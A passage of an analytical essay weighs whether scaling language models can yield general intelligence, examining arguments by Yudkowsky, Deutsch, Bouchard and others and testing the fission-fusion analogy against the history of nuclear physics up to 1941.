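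Yudkowsky supports the parable with a real case. If a burglar alarm goes off, there has probably been a burglary, but news of a small earthquake makes a burglary less likely. In ordinary logic, new facts never invalidate a conclusion, so AI researchers invented dozens of special logics to handle such cases. Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities then explained the whole pattern compactly. Yudkowsky concludes that people who lack the key insight cannot see why their clever ideas will fail. He writes, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." This claim goes well beyond the example, which doesn't show that only an insight could have solved the problem.

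The physicist David Deutsch is more hopeful about AGI. His essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, argues that AGI must be possible because a brain is a physical object, and a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process in as much detail as you like. Yet he says the field had made no progress in six decades because it lacked a philosophical account of how people create new explanations. He thinks they do it by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper held, but nobody knows how to program a computer to do this.

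Deutsch bases his case against gradual improvement on what a programmer can specify. For a program that converts temperatures, the programmer can specify the right output for each input in advance. Nobody can do this for a program meant to explain dark matter, since anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have them. Deutsch thought that IBM's Watson, which beat the best human player at *Jeopardy!*, was the same kind of program as the temperature converter. ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) quotes his conclusion that better performance at existing tasks will not produce AGI, "no matter by how much" it improves.

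However, you can often check an answer that you could not have listed in advance. A computer can verify a new proof or compare a proposed explanation with existing measurements, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems uses this ability to check answers. Deutsch's argument is stronger where no such check exists. Many bad explanations fit the measurements, and nobody can fully state what makes an explanation good.

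exde601e's blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) quotes Deutsch's essay, in which he compares hoping to create an AGI without understanding in detail how it works to "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". The comparison works because adding floors gives a building no lift. But scale has given language models abilities that smaller ones lacked, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. A critic who uses the comparison therefore has to show separately that the abilities still missing are of a different kind.

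Deutsch finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough". People can create explanations and apes cannot, so he infers that the information needed for this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The same facts could support scaling, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a small genetic change might have produced more of the same tissue instead of a new principle. The ability may also depend on much that people and chimpanzees share, in which case knowing only the differences would not be enough to build it.

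Deutsch has since described evidence that would change his mind. In *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, The Decoder reports his response to a test proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it, Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence. He doesn't exclude systems produced by scaling, so his position is less absolute than the skyscraper comparison suggests.

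### Bouchard's unsolved problems

Deutsch's single idea is hard to look for, because nobody can describe it. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a more concrete version of the argument, with a list of six research problems that AGI requires and scaling will not solve:

- hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task such as making a sandwich into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones still
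- continual learning, so that a system goes on learning after its training ends
- learning from video, which has no convenient unit like the word
- data efficiency, or learning from few examples
- generalisation to situations unlike the training data
- reliability, since many jobs require almost no mistakes

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, uses AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, to measure the data problem. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard assumes that a human professional practices 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, a large overestimate that still comes to only 23 years. By this estimate, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The figure ignores whatever human players inherit from evolution, so, like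 Chollet's measure, it depends on what counts as practice.

Bouchard argues that, for many skills, proponents of scaling can't make up for this ratio by supplying 2,500 times as much data, because the data doesn't exist. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions are available, for example, and business negotiations happen in private. Strategies also change, so a system that needs thousands of times more practice than its opponents will always be behind. Computing power is also in short supply. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that another increase in reinforcement learning as large as the one developers have already made would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year.

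These arguments are better than simply claiming that some insight is missing, because researchers can test them. They can also go out of date. For example, Bouchard asked why no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and AI systems have since proved important new theorems.

The post shifts between the weak conclusion and a much bolder forecast. Bouchard writes that we have "no particular reason to think the knowledge will be obtained soon", and that nobody has any idea when researchers will solve the video problem. But the post also puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000, and a later note puts it below 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034. Not knowing when the knowledge will arrive cannot justify numbers that low. Someone who thought AGI equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years would give it a 0.7 percent chance of arriving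 in the next seven, which is seven times Bouchard's upper limit for 2032.

The list of problems could justify such numbers only if the problems are largely independent. Suppose researchers have a 30 percent chance of solving each one by 2032. If the six are independent, the chance of solving them all is 0.3^6, or about 0.07 percent. If one discovery about learning would solve all six, the chance is 30 percent. Data efficiency, continual learning and generalisation look closely related, so independence is hard to believe. Deutsch, who like Bouchard objects to extrapolating unexplained trends, thinks one idea may be enough.

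### Whether AGI needs an insight that nobody has

Some AI researchers deny that a basic insight is missing. In his reply to Deutsch, Ben Goertzel blamed the lack of AGI on weak hardware, little funding, and the difficulty of getting many complicated components to work together. ArnoldIT reproduces the reply but mistakenly credits it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel pointed out that society should give its AGI money to philosophers of mind if Deutsch is right, but should give most of it to people who build large integrated systems if Goertzel is right. Goertzel's approach requires more than scaling, since somebody has to design the components and fit them together, but he regards this as engineering that needs no breakthrough in philosophy.

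General intelligence might not have a single basic principle. In a comment on Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about Deutsch's essay, a reader imagines engineers who give up on AGI and build only specialised programs. They add a program that picks a specialist for each problem. It sometimes picks the wrong one, and a few of these mistakes solve problems that none of the specialists was built for, so the engineers add another program to spot and keep those solutions. The commenter asks whether, after enough of these additions, anyone could tell the result from an AGI. Another reader objects that people are good at mathematics, science and government, for which evolution can hardly have provided specialists, so something more flexible must be at work. This is a reasonable point about how people came to be intelligent, but it doesn't show that a machine has to work the same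 way.

The post accepts that AGI may need a philosophical breakthrough but suggests that perhaps "the practicalities come first" and the theory follows. It also identifies a gap in Popper's philosophy, which Deutsch favours. Any set of facts is compatible with an enormous number of hypotheses, and Popper's advice to guess and then criticise doesn't help anyone choose which to try first. His account therefore describes the missing ability without explaining it, and a programmer who accepted all of it would still not know what code to write.

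The premise that nobody has the insight can also be challenged. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, describes a common belief among AI researchers that training large neural networks on large datasets was the fundamental breakthrough, and that any remaining ideas are minor by comparison. Thomas rejects this and calls progress towards AGI "theory-limited". But if a method that works can count as an insight, these researchers may already have it.

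If "insight" means an explanation of intelligence, the second premise is much easier to defend, because no such explanation is widely accepted. But it is then less obvious that building AGI requires one. An AGI must contain whatever makes intelligence work, just as a calculator must contain some procedure for adding, but it doesn't follow that a person must be able to state how it works. The argument must use "insight" in the same sense throughout. In this sense, the first premise amounts to the claim that a machine cannot contain a principle its builders do not know. The third premise is nearly the same claim, limited to machines made by scaling.

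### Whether language models refute the parable

Yudkowsky's parable has drawn particular criticism because it mocked a remedy that resembles what AI companies later did. *The world where LLMs are possible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the parable's suggestion that an artificial adder should learn to understand natural language and get its knowledge by exploring the web. Language models get their knowledge in much this way. The essay concludes that the approach works, and asks why such a sensible argument led to such a bad prediction.

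The essay argues that arithmetic was a poor analogy for intelligence. Language is much more complicated than addition, so learning language is a roundabout way to learn to add, and someone who cannot build an adder has little hope of building a machine that understands English. But language is part of intelligence, and so is induction, the ability to get from examples to a general rule. Learning both is therefore a natural route to the whole, especially when people have written down most of what they know. According to the essay, Yudkowsky probably expected intelligence to have a core simpler than language, from which all the separate abilities would follow. The comparison with arithmetic would be apt if intelligence had such a core. The essay grants that he may still be right, and treats the success of language models as evidence against this view, not proof.

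A defender of the parable can reply that it was about understanding, not feasibility. Suppose the people in the story built a machine that read the web and learned to add. They would have a good calculator but still not know what addition is. Much of the text supports this reading. Yudkowsky complains that none of the people in the story is trying to make numbers stop being mysterious, and intelligence remains mysterious despite the success of language models.

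But he also says that the clever ideas for getting round ignorance "never work", and he uses reading the web as an example. Language models are evidence against this claim about feasibility, though they don't refute it completely, because they may stop short of AGI. Without the claim, the parable would avoid this evidence, but it would show only that builders can remain ignorant, which is no reason to doubt that they will succeed by scaling.

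### Whether a system can learn what its builders do not know

According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a proponent of strict scaling has to believe that the structure of general intelligence is hidden in the statistical patterns of a large and varied enough body of data, and that a large enough model will extract it. The builders do not need to understand that structure themselves because training will find it, just as evolution produced human intelligence without a theory.

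Something like this has happened with addition. In 2023 Neel Nanda and other researchers examined a small neural network that had learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where the count returns to zero after 112. The network trained on only 30 percent of the possible sums. At first it memorised them and failed on the rest, as the calculators in the parable would, but with much more training it got nearly all the others right too. The researchers found that it was treating each number as a rotation around a circle and combining the rotations. The example is tiny, and the network could not add numbers outside its range, but it shows that training on part of a table can produce a rule that the builders did not put in.

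*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* doubts that this extends to intelligence as a whole. It argues that scale only turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence", which covers more tasks but still depends on people to redesign the system when it needs to do something new. This objection is serious only if scaling cannot broaden a system beyond some limit. Otherwise, scaling could lead to a system that can do every kind of intellectual work and learn new kinds, which would be an AGI even if the earlier systems were narrow.

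Thomas gives a reason to think there is a limit. A network with a given design can compute only a certain family of functions. Training picks one function from that family, and more training picks a better one, but neither training nor inference-time computation adds new functions to the family. If the ideas a system needs lie outside its family, no amount of training will reach them. Thomas compares a language model to a pocket calculator, whose fixed circuits also limit what it can do.

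This argument is hard to use against scaling, because scaling changes the family. A larger network can compute functions that a smaller one cannot, and Thomas says that a longer context or an external memory also enlarges the range. He objects that engineers make these changes from outside, whereas a general intelligence would revise its own ideas. That objection matters more for whether a particular model is already an AGI than for whether engineers who keep enlarging their models will eventually have one. Even a fixed family may be large enough, since a person also has to think with a brain of a particular design.

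Thomas's second argument is based on a theorem about cause and effect. Suppose a barometer reads low on 30 days out of 100, and storms occur on exactly those 30 days. The records fit the theory that low readings cause storms, and they also fit the theory that low air pressure causes both. If somebody held the needle down every day, there would be 100 stormy days under the first theory but still only 30 under the second. No quantity of weather records can show which theory is right. Thomas concludes that a system which only observes cannot, in general, learn what would happen if it acted.

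The theorem is correct, but it applies only to purely observational data. Text from the internet includes reports of experiments and explanations of why barometers don't cause storms. A model that runs programs or laboratory equipment can also act and observe the results. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that passive prediction would be enough, but a much weaker reason to doubt scaling in the broad sense that includes reinforcement learning.

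An AI system might also supply the missing insight more directly, by doing research. Scaling would produce a capable AI researcher, which would then discover the method that leads to AGI. Critics reply, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, that current architectures may be unable to reach AGI or to invent the architectures that could. Bouchard argues that people must first invent a system that can invent things.

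Inventing a new method may not require general intelligence, so that does not settle the matter. A system could be good at AI research and bad at psychotherapy or running a business, and it could try far more ideas than a human team. If such a system found the missing method, the strict claim that scaling alone is enough would be false, because a new idea was also needed. But the people who expected scaling to lead to AGI would still have been right, and no human would have needed the insight first.

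The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that enlarging a system cannot supply a missing insight. To reach the strong conclusion, critics would have to prove that no larger version of today's systems could acquire whatever intelligence requires. Neither Bui nor Thomas has proved this, and it is hard to see how anyone could without the theory of intelligence that critics say is missing.

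The weak conclusion requires much less, only that proponents have no good evidence that training will find what people have not. A network once discovered a rule for addition, but that is little reason to expect a larger one to discover everything that general intelligence involves. Proponents must rely mainly on the record of what systems have gained as they grew, and on the assumption that the gains will continue until nothing important is missing.

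## The comparison with fission and fusion

Even people who doubt that scaling will reach AGI mostly accept that it has brought large gains. The fission-fusion analogy is an attempt to explain how such gains could continue indefinitely without ever adding up to AGI. It circulates without a clear originator or a standard wording, and people who compare AI with nuclear technology may be making any of three arguments:

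- **Different process:** Fusion is a different reaction from fission, so no amount of fission turns into fusion. Likewise, no amount of language modelling turns into general intelligence.
- **Fusion delay:** Physicists understand fusion, yet nobody sells fusion power. Nobody understands general intelligence, so AGI should be further off.
- **Theory first:** Physicists had a theory of the chain reaction before they had a bomb. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so they should not expect AGI yet.

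Only the different-process argument implies that scaling is bound to fail. The fusion-delay argument is about timing, so someone could accept it and still think that scaling will eventually work. The theory-first argument is the understanding-first argument plus a historical example.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish whether scaling will keep improving AI from whether progress "is pointed at the right destination". The different-process argument concerns only the second question, so a critic can make it while accepting all the gains that scaling has brought.

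### How to test an analogy

Someone who argues by analogy notes that two things are alike in some known respects and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 he noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they had living creatures too. Most of these similarities have little to do with life.

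Counting similarities is therefore a poor test. In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed looking at how the features within each case are connected. The shared features must be causally related to the feature that the argument carries over, and the second case must not be known to lack anything essential to the first. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a fluid, whose total amount stays the same as it flows. Hesse thought the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists discovered that the total amount of heat can change.

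Hesse's causal requirement is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but it was still a good argument. The philosopher Paul Bartha's later test allows for such cases. It has two conditions:

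- In the familiar case, there must be a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the further feature.
- There must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference that would break it.

Whether an analogy is good enough also depends on how much it is meant to prove. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the other planets. We also know little about intelligence. An analogy might be enough to show that scaling could stop short of AGI, but it would have to be extremely good to show that scaling will stop short.

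### Whether AGI is a different process

The different-process argument matches up the two cases as follows:

| Feature | Nuclear energy | AI | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What already works | Fission | Large language models | Yes |
| What people hope for | Fusion power | AGI | Yes |
| Result of enlarging what works | More of the same reaction | Lower error, and some abilities that smaller models lacked | Partly |
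| What defines the goal | The reaction that takes place | What the system can do and learn | No |
| What the goal requires | Physicists know | Nobody knows | No |
| Why enlarging what works cannot reach the goal | Physicists can derive it | Critics have only partial arguments | Not established |

The nuclear side easily meets Bartha's first condition, because we know exactly why a larger fission reactor is not a step towards a fusion reactor. Nuclei of medium weight, around that of iron, are the most tightly bound. Splitting a very heavy nucleus and joining two very light ones both release energy because the products are closer to that weight. A uranium nucleus might split into barium and krypton. A larger fission reactor makes more fragments like these, and joining them together again would absorb energy. Fusion power needs different fuel, usually forms of hydrogen, at temperatures above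 100 million degrees.

The AI side has no equivalent explanation, so the argument fails the second condition. The difficulty is easier to see when we write the argument out without the physics:

1. AGI requires a different process from the one that language models use.
2. Enlarging a process does not turn it into a different process.
3. So enlarging language models will not produce AGI.

Nuclear physics illustrates the second step, which few people would dispute. The disagreement is about the first step, which the argument assumes but needs to prove, and facts about nuclei are irrelevant to it. Someone who thinks general intelligence is what language models already do, only done much better, will reject the first step even if they accept everything the critic says about fission.

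A proponent of scaling could choose a different nuclear example. In a small lump of uranium-235, so many neutrons escape through the surface that a chain reaction dies out. In a large enough lump, the reaction sustains itself and can cause an explosion, so adding more of the same material makes an enormous difference. But this comparison is just as circular, because it assumes that AGI is the same process as current AI on a larger scale. To tell which comparison is right, we would have to know so much about intelligence that we wouldn't need either.

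Fusion and AGI are also defined differently. Physicists define fusion by what happens to the nuclei, so a fission reactor cannot count as a fusion reactor however well it performs. Most people in this dispute define AGI by what a system can do and learn, and any process that produces those abilities would count. A fairer nuclear equivalent of AGI would be "a reactor that can power a city". The first fission reactor produced about half a watt when it started up in 1942, and after a great deal of engineering, larger ones eventually powered cities.

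A critic can still argue that the abilities require a different process. Bouchard did so without mentioning nuclear physics, by distinguishing generalisation from training. A model that can do more things because its developers trained it on data about more things hasn't become better at dealing with situations the data did not cover. This is the closest parallel in AI to getting more fission from a bigger reactor. Bouchard thought that scaling improved generalisation very little, if at all, and doubted that even a million times more data and computation would be enough for a language model to have its first correct and novel idea in physics or philosophy.

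Unlike the nuclear comparison, evidence of this kind could support the first step of the argument. It can also weaken that step. AI systems have since proved theorems, which is hard to reconcile with such a low estimate, although mathematics is unusually easy to check and the developers of these systems did more than make a text predictor larger.

Critics also disagree about which part of current AI is the wrong process. Transformer reports that some researchers blame the structure of language models, which they think can never represent the world as people do, while others suspect the way developers train them. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* notes that Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, although not language models. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The post itself predicts that AGI will use neural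 networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well.

If this is right, the gap between today's models and AGI may be smaller than the comparison with fusion implies. Whether two processes count as different depends on the level of detail at which we compare them. A language model and a future AGI might differ in structure but learn by the same general method. In that case, the strict claim that scaling alone is enough would be false, but much of what developers have learned from scaling would still apply to AGI.

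Another problem with the comparison is that a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to supply the heat and pressure that start fusion. Making fission bombs bigger was not enough to produce a hydrogen bomb, which needed separate fuel and a new design. But fission was still essential, and a proponent of the scale-plus-ideas claim could say the same of language models.

### Fusion power as a yardstick

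World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) applies to AGI the old joke that fusion power is always 20 years away. The joke is a fair warning about confident forecasts, but two technologies can both be late for unrelated reasons. The post attributes part of fusion's delay to a "shoestring budget", which is no longer a plausible explanation for delays in AI.

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a proper argument out of the comparison. It uses three criteria:

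| Criterion | Fusion | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Fully understood | No agreement on the underlying rules |
| Blueprint | Scientists agree that it will work | General agreement that existing ones will not work at any scale |
| Funding | Tens of billions of dollars, from a worldwide consortium | Tens of millions for the largest projects, which people often call too expensive |

The post concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. The post also gives less than even odds that fusion will achieve "positive energy" by 2035, a target date for ITER, the international experimental reactor under construction in France.

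By the funding criterion, AGI should now come before fusion. Writing in Fortune (2025), Marcus estimated that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that more data and chips would lead to AGI, many times what the post gives for fusion. But Marcus cites the figure to criticise the investors, and large sums can go to bad ideas. A commenter on the LessWrong post had already objected that funding depends on the opinions of politicians and laypeople, and so is weak evidence about the technology. The commenter also thought the post should have compared ITER's construction cost with what all AI researchers spend on hardware over a similar period, not with the cost of training one model.

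The blueprint criterion was disputed from the start. The same commenter denied that scientists agree that tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot fuel in magnetic fields, will supply practically useful energy. The author replied that about 99 percent of people who have studied fusion think a tokamak can reach a Q above 1, where Q is the power released by fusion divided by the power used to heat the fuel. Both claims can be true, because a tokamak can pass the author's test and still be useless as a power station. A reactor that uses 50 megawatts of heating and has a Q of 1 gives off 100 megawatts of heat, including the 50 that went in. If the plant turns 40 percent of that heat into electricity, it produces 40 megawatts, which is less than it used.

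For AI, the claim of general agreement is now too strong, because people such as Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei think existing methods may be enough or nearly enough.

The remaining criterion, about laws, still holds, and the author relies on it most. In reply to a comment, the author stresses that we know in detail what a fusion reactor requires, and that one is still at least 15 years away. This implies that a technology we understand less must take longer, which doesn't follow. As another commenter observes, we can use the laws of physics to estimate roughly how hard fusion is and to rule out many approaches. We understand fusion well enough to know that it is late because extremely hot fuel is hard to confine. Our ignorance about AGI doesn't imply that it faces an equally large obstacle, so it could take less time than fusion or more.

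Another commenter tried to settle the order by arguing that experts keep underestimating how long fusion will take and overestimating how long AI will take. The author replied that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Both have a point, because whether AI forecasts have been too optimistic depends on the period and on whether we count forecasts of AGI or of particular AI abilities.

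Another commenter questioned whether the three criteria predict anything. Hitler planned a European railway with tracks 3 metres apart, about twice the standard width. It needed no major new technology, yet nobody built it, while people did land on the moon and invent smartphones. The example shows that a technology also needs people who still want it, and that understanding alone is a poor guide to which technologies will come first. One failed railway doesn't refute a general tendency for well-understood projects to succeed.

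A third objection is that only controlled fusion is hard. Fusion bombs have existed for about 70 years, and the commenter suggests that AGI may be more like a bomb than a reactor, because it would sustain itself once achieved. The same commenter also gives a reason to think the opposite. Fusion arises spontaneously in stars throughout the universe, while nobody has observed intelligence anywhere but Earth. Neither comparison helps much in predicting when AGI will arrive. The first assumes that AGI needs no delicate control, which is a guess about how it works. The second is about how often intelligence arises naturally, and engineers routinely build things that never arise naturally.

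### When money can buy a breakthrough

The theory-first argument has a better historical basis, because the physicists' success was clearly connected to their theory. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) illustrates this with a hypothetical US attempt to build an atomic bomb in 1932. Even with 40 percent of the country's economic output, the project would probably not have produced a working bomb by 1935. The science was too immature, and nobody had divided the problem into parts such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives, so the government would not have known what to spend the money on. By 1942, physicists had a much clearer idea of how to build a bomb, and the Manhattan Project could work on many parts at once.

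Levin and Maas describe this difference in terms of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it up and work on it in parallel. When the surface area is small, progress may depend on a few thinkers making one discovery after another, and hiring thousands more researchers hardly helps. Once it is large enough for a huge project to finish the job within several years, they say the field is on a "runway". The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output at their peak. The same share of the American economy when Levin and Maas were writing would be about $80 billion a year, some forty times the projected annual cost of building ITER.

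They use nuclear history to ask how we could tell whether AGI is one Manhattan Project away, and they consider three answers:

- AI still needs more basic research before it reaches the runway. They thought this the most likely in 2020.
- AI is already on the runway, because researchers have made the necessary breakthroughs and a system like GPT-3 mainly needs to be larger.
- There is no runway, because one late discovery will suddenly turn existing technology into AGI.

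The second possibility is close to the scaling-only claim, and the third resembles David Deutsch's suggestion that a single idea is missing. Levin and Maas would find the third surprising, because all the projects they consider most comparable, including Apollo and the Human Genome Project, took large engineering efforts. But those are all famous megaprojects, so we should expect them to have needed such efforts. A list of breakthroughs that came from a single discovery would suggest the opposite.

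Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a field is approaching the runway:

- researchers have identified sub-problems that would add up to AGI if they solved them all
- they can estimate how performance depends on computation, data and other resources
- progress depends more on things money can buy than on rare scientific talent
- there are several ways round each likely obstacle
- researchers can test ideas quickly
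- companies and governments behave as though they know how to use far more money

The first two together would be the most useful kind of theory here, and neither requires an explanation of intelligence. Current AI only partly meets them. Bouchard's six unsolved problems are a possible list of sub-problems, but nobody knows whether the list is complete. Scaling laws relate resources to prediction error, not to AGI.

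The last sign has changed most. Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. They reasoned that those companies would have invested far more if anyone had made a convincing case that AGI was within reach. They also assumed that private companies could not afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Marcus's half a trillion dollars would cover about six years of spending at $80 billion a year.

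By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this spending is evidence that AI has moved closer to the runway, or at least that well-informed people think so. The evidence is not strong, because companies can earn money from systems that fall well short of AGI and so may spend without expecting to reach it. Funders can also be wrong about how close AGI is. From 1983 to 1993 the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on a programme that Levin and Maas describe as a premature attempt at what we would now call AGI.

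The sign about quick tests points to a weakness in the theory-first argument. The builders of the atomic bomb needed theory partly because they could not start with a very small bomb and gradually enlarge it. A mass of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction doesn't produce a small nuclear explosion, and enriched uranium was far too scarce for much trial and error. AI developers can train hundreds of small models, keep whatever works and try it on a larger one. This is a critical difference in Bartha's sense, because experiments on small models can do part of what the physicists needed theory to do. They cannot do all of it, because they don't show whether a model of any size would be an AGI.

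## What nuclear history shows about theory and scale

Physicists discovered fusion before fission, the reverse of the order that the fission-fusion analogy suggests. They fused light nuclei in a laboratory in 1934, but nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split until the end of 1938. A fission reactor was running four years later, while fusion still supplies no electricity. Four episodes from this history bear on the three versions of the analogy (different process, fusion delay and theory first), but they don't all support the same conclusion. The episodes differ in what physicists understood beforehand and in what they gained by building bigger.

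### The discovery of fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester about recent experiments in splitting atoms. Within two days, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that the experiments had proved hopes of atomic power to be moonshine. The journal Nature's account, quoted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011), called such expectations "the merest moonshine".

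Backreaction argues that Rutherford's remark was perfectly reasonable in context, though people often describe it as a great scientist's blunder. He was discussing a new machine that fired protons at nuclei. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* explains that accelerating the protons would take more energy than the reactions released. For example, if accelerating one proton takes 0.5 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is a tiny unit of energy) and a successful hit releases 17 million, the hit releases 34 times the energy used on that proton. But nearly all the protons miss. If one in a million hits, the machine uses 500,000 million electronvolts for every 17 million released, and firing twice as many protons would double the loss.

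Rutherford therefore had a sound argument that scaling up the same method would never produce useful power. This is a good early example of the different-process argument, and it worked because he could do the calculation. But he also said he thought people were unlikely ever to get commercially useful energy from the atom. That claim covered every possible method, including those nobody had thought of, and his calculation did not support it.

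Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London and soon thought of another method. Neutrons, discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would double each round. Starting from one neutron, it would reach 1,024 after ten rounds without any accelerator. Szilard saw that the lump of material would have to be large enough to keep most of the neutrons from escaping, and he applied for a patent in the spring of 1934.

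He therefore had the basic theory of the chain reaction almost five years before anyone knew of a substance that could sustain one. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He then wanted to test all 92 known elements, but few other physicists were interested.

By then Enrico Fermi was splitting uranium in Rome without knowing it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), he bombarded uranium, element 92, with neutrons in 1934 and seemed to have made elements 93 and 94. Some of the other products did not fit anywhere near uranium in the periodic table. Nobody realised for nearly five years that these were fragments of split nuclei. In the meantime Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize for his work on elements heavier than uranium.

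Existing theory was part of the reason physicists did not recognize fission sooner. Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, explain that physicists had only seen nuclei emit small particles, with one or two units of charge. They therefore assumed that bombarding uranium with neutrons had to produce elements close to uranium. When one product behaved like osmium, element 76, they took it for an undiscovered element 94 with similar chemistry. They had considered much lighter products, but "always rejected" them "for physical reasons". A uranium nucleus would have had to emit many charged particles in quick succession, which the accepted theory of how particles escape from nuclei practically excluded. The theory was right about that process, but nobody had applied it to a nucleus that divides in two.

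In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, were studying a product they had taken for radium, which closely resembles barium. They could not separate it from barium, although they easily separated real radium from barium in the same experiment, so the product had to be barium itself. Barium, element 56, is lighter than uranium by about 98 units of mass, whereas earlier products had seemed to differ from uranium by only one or two.

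Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with him until she escaped from Germany that summer. *An Act of Creation* (Stuewer, 2013) reconstructs how she and her nephew, Otto Frisch, explained the result during a Christmas holiday in Sweden. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid, a model already ten years old. Surface tension holds the drop together, while the electric charge of its protons pushes it apart. Frisch estimated that the two would cancel out around element 100, so uranium was near the limit and a single neutron might be enough to split it.

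He also calculated that the two halves would fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy. Meitner got the same figure from the known masses of heavy and medium-weight nuclei. Burning an atom of carbon releases about 4 electronvolts, so splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 50 million times as much.

When Frisch told Niels Bohr, the leading nuclear theorist of the time, about fission, Bohr exclaimed "what fools we have been". Frisch later remarked that fission "could have been foreseen if only we had been clever enough" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). Bohr had used the liquid-drop model himself, and Stuewer asks why he missed what Meitner and Frisch saw. One group of physicists had used the model to calculate how much energy holds a nucleus together. Bohr's own group in Copenhagen had used it to study how a nucleus shakes when something hits it. He expected harder hits to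 knock out one particle, then several, and eventually to blow the nucleus to pieces. Meitner knew the first body of work well and Frisch knew the second.

Physicists thus had the theory they needed but did not predict fission from it. An observer in 1937 would have had no good reason to expect fission, which was discovered the following year. Scale contributed almost nothing to the discovery, since the decisive work was careful chemistry on a small sample. The discovery counts against the theory-first argument if that argument means that only people who already understand a breakthrough can make it. But it does not support the view that breakthroughs come from enlarging what already works.

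The discovery of fission also left experts unsure whether a chain reaction was possible. Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!", according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When asked what he meant, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he then put at 10 percent. His estimate may have been reasonable, because nobody had yet shown that splitting uranium released extra neutrons. By April 1939, his team and Szilard's had published measurements showing that it did.

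### The first reactor

Whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction came down to one number, the multiplication factor k. This is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Some neutrons split uranium nuclei and so produce new neutrons, while others escape or end up in nuclei that do not split. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, gives a simple example. If 100 neutrons lead to 105 new ones, k is 1.05 and the reaction grows. If they lead to 99, k is 0.99 and it dies out. A small difference in k matters enormously after many generations:

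| k | Neutrons at the start | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 100 | 25 | Practically none |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90 | 37 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 100 | 163 | 13,150 |

A larger pile, as physicists called the early reactors, has a higher k because a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. Doubling every dimension of a pile gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface. But enlarging a pile doesn't stop impurities from absorbing neutrons. Physicists therefore worked out what k would be in an infinitely large pile, from which no neutrons escape. If that value is below 1, no pile with the same materials and layout can sustain a chain reaction, however big it is.

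In autumn 1941 Fermi reported a k of about 0.87. Smyth writes that by the end of that year physicists almost completely understood the general theory of this kind of chain reaction but were still unsure of the numbers that went into it. They agreed that purer materials and a better layout would raise k, but nobody could say for certain that it would pass 1.

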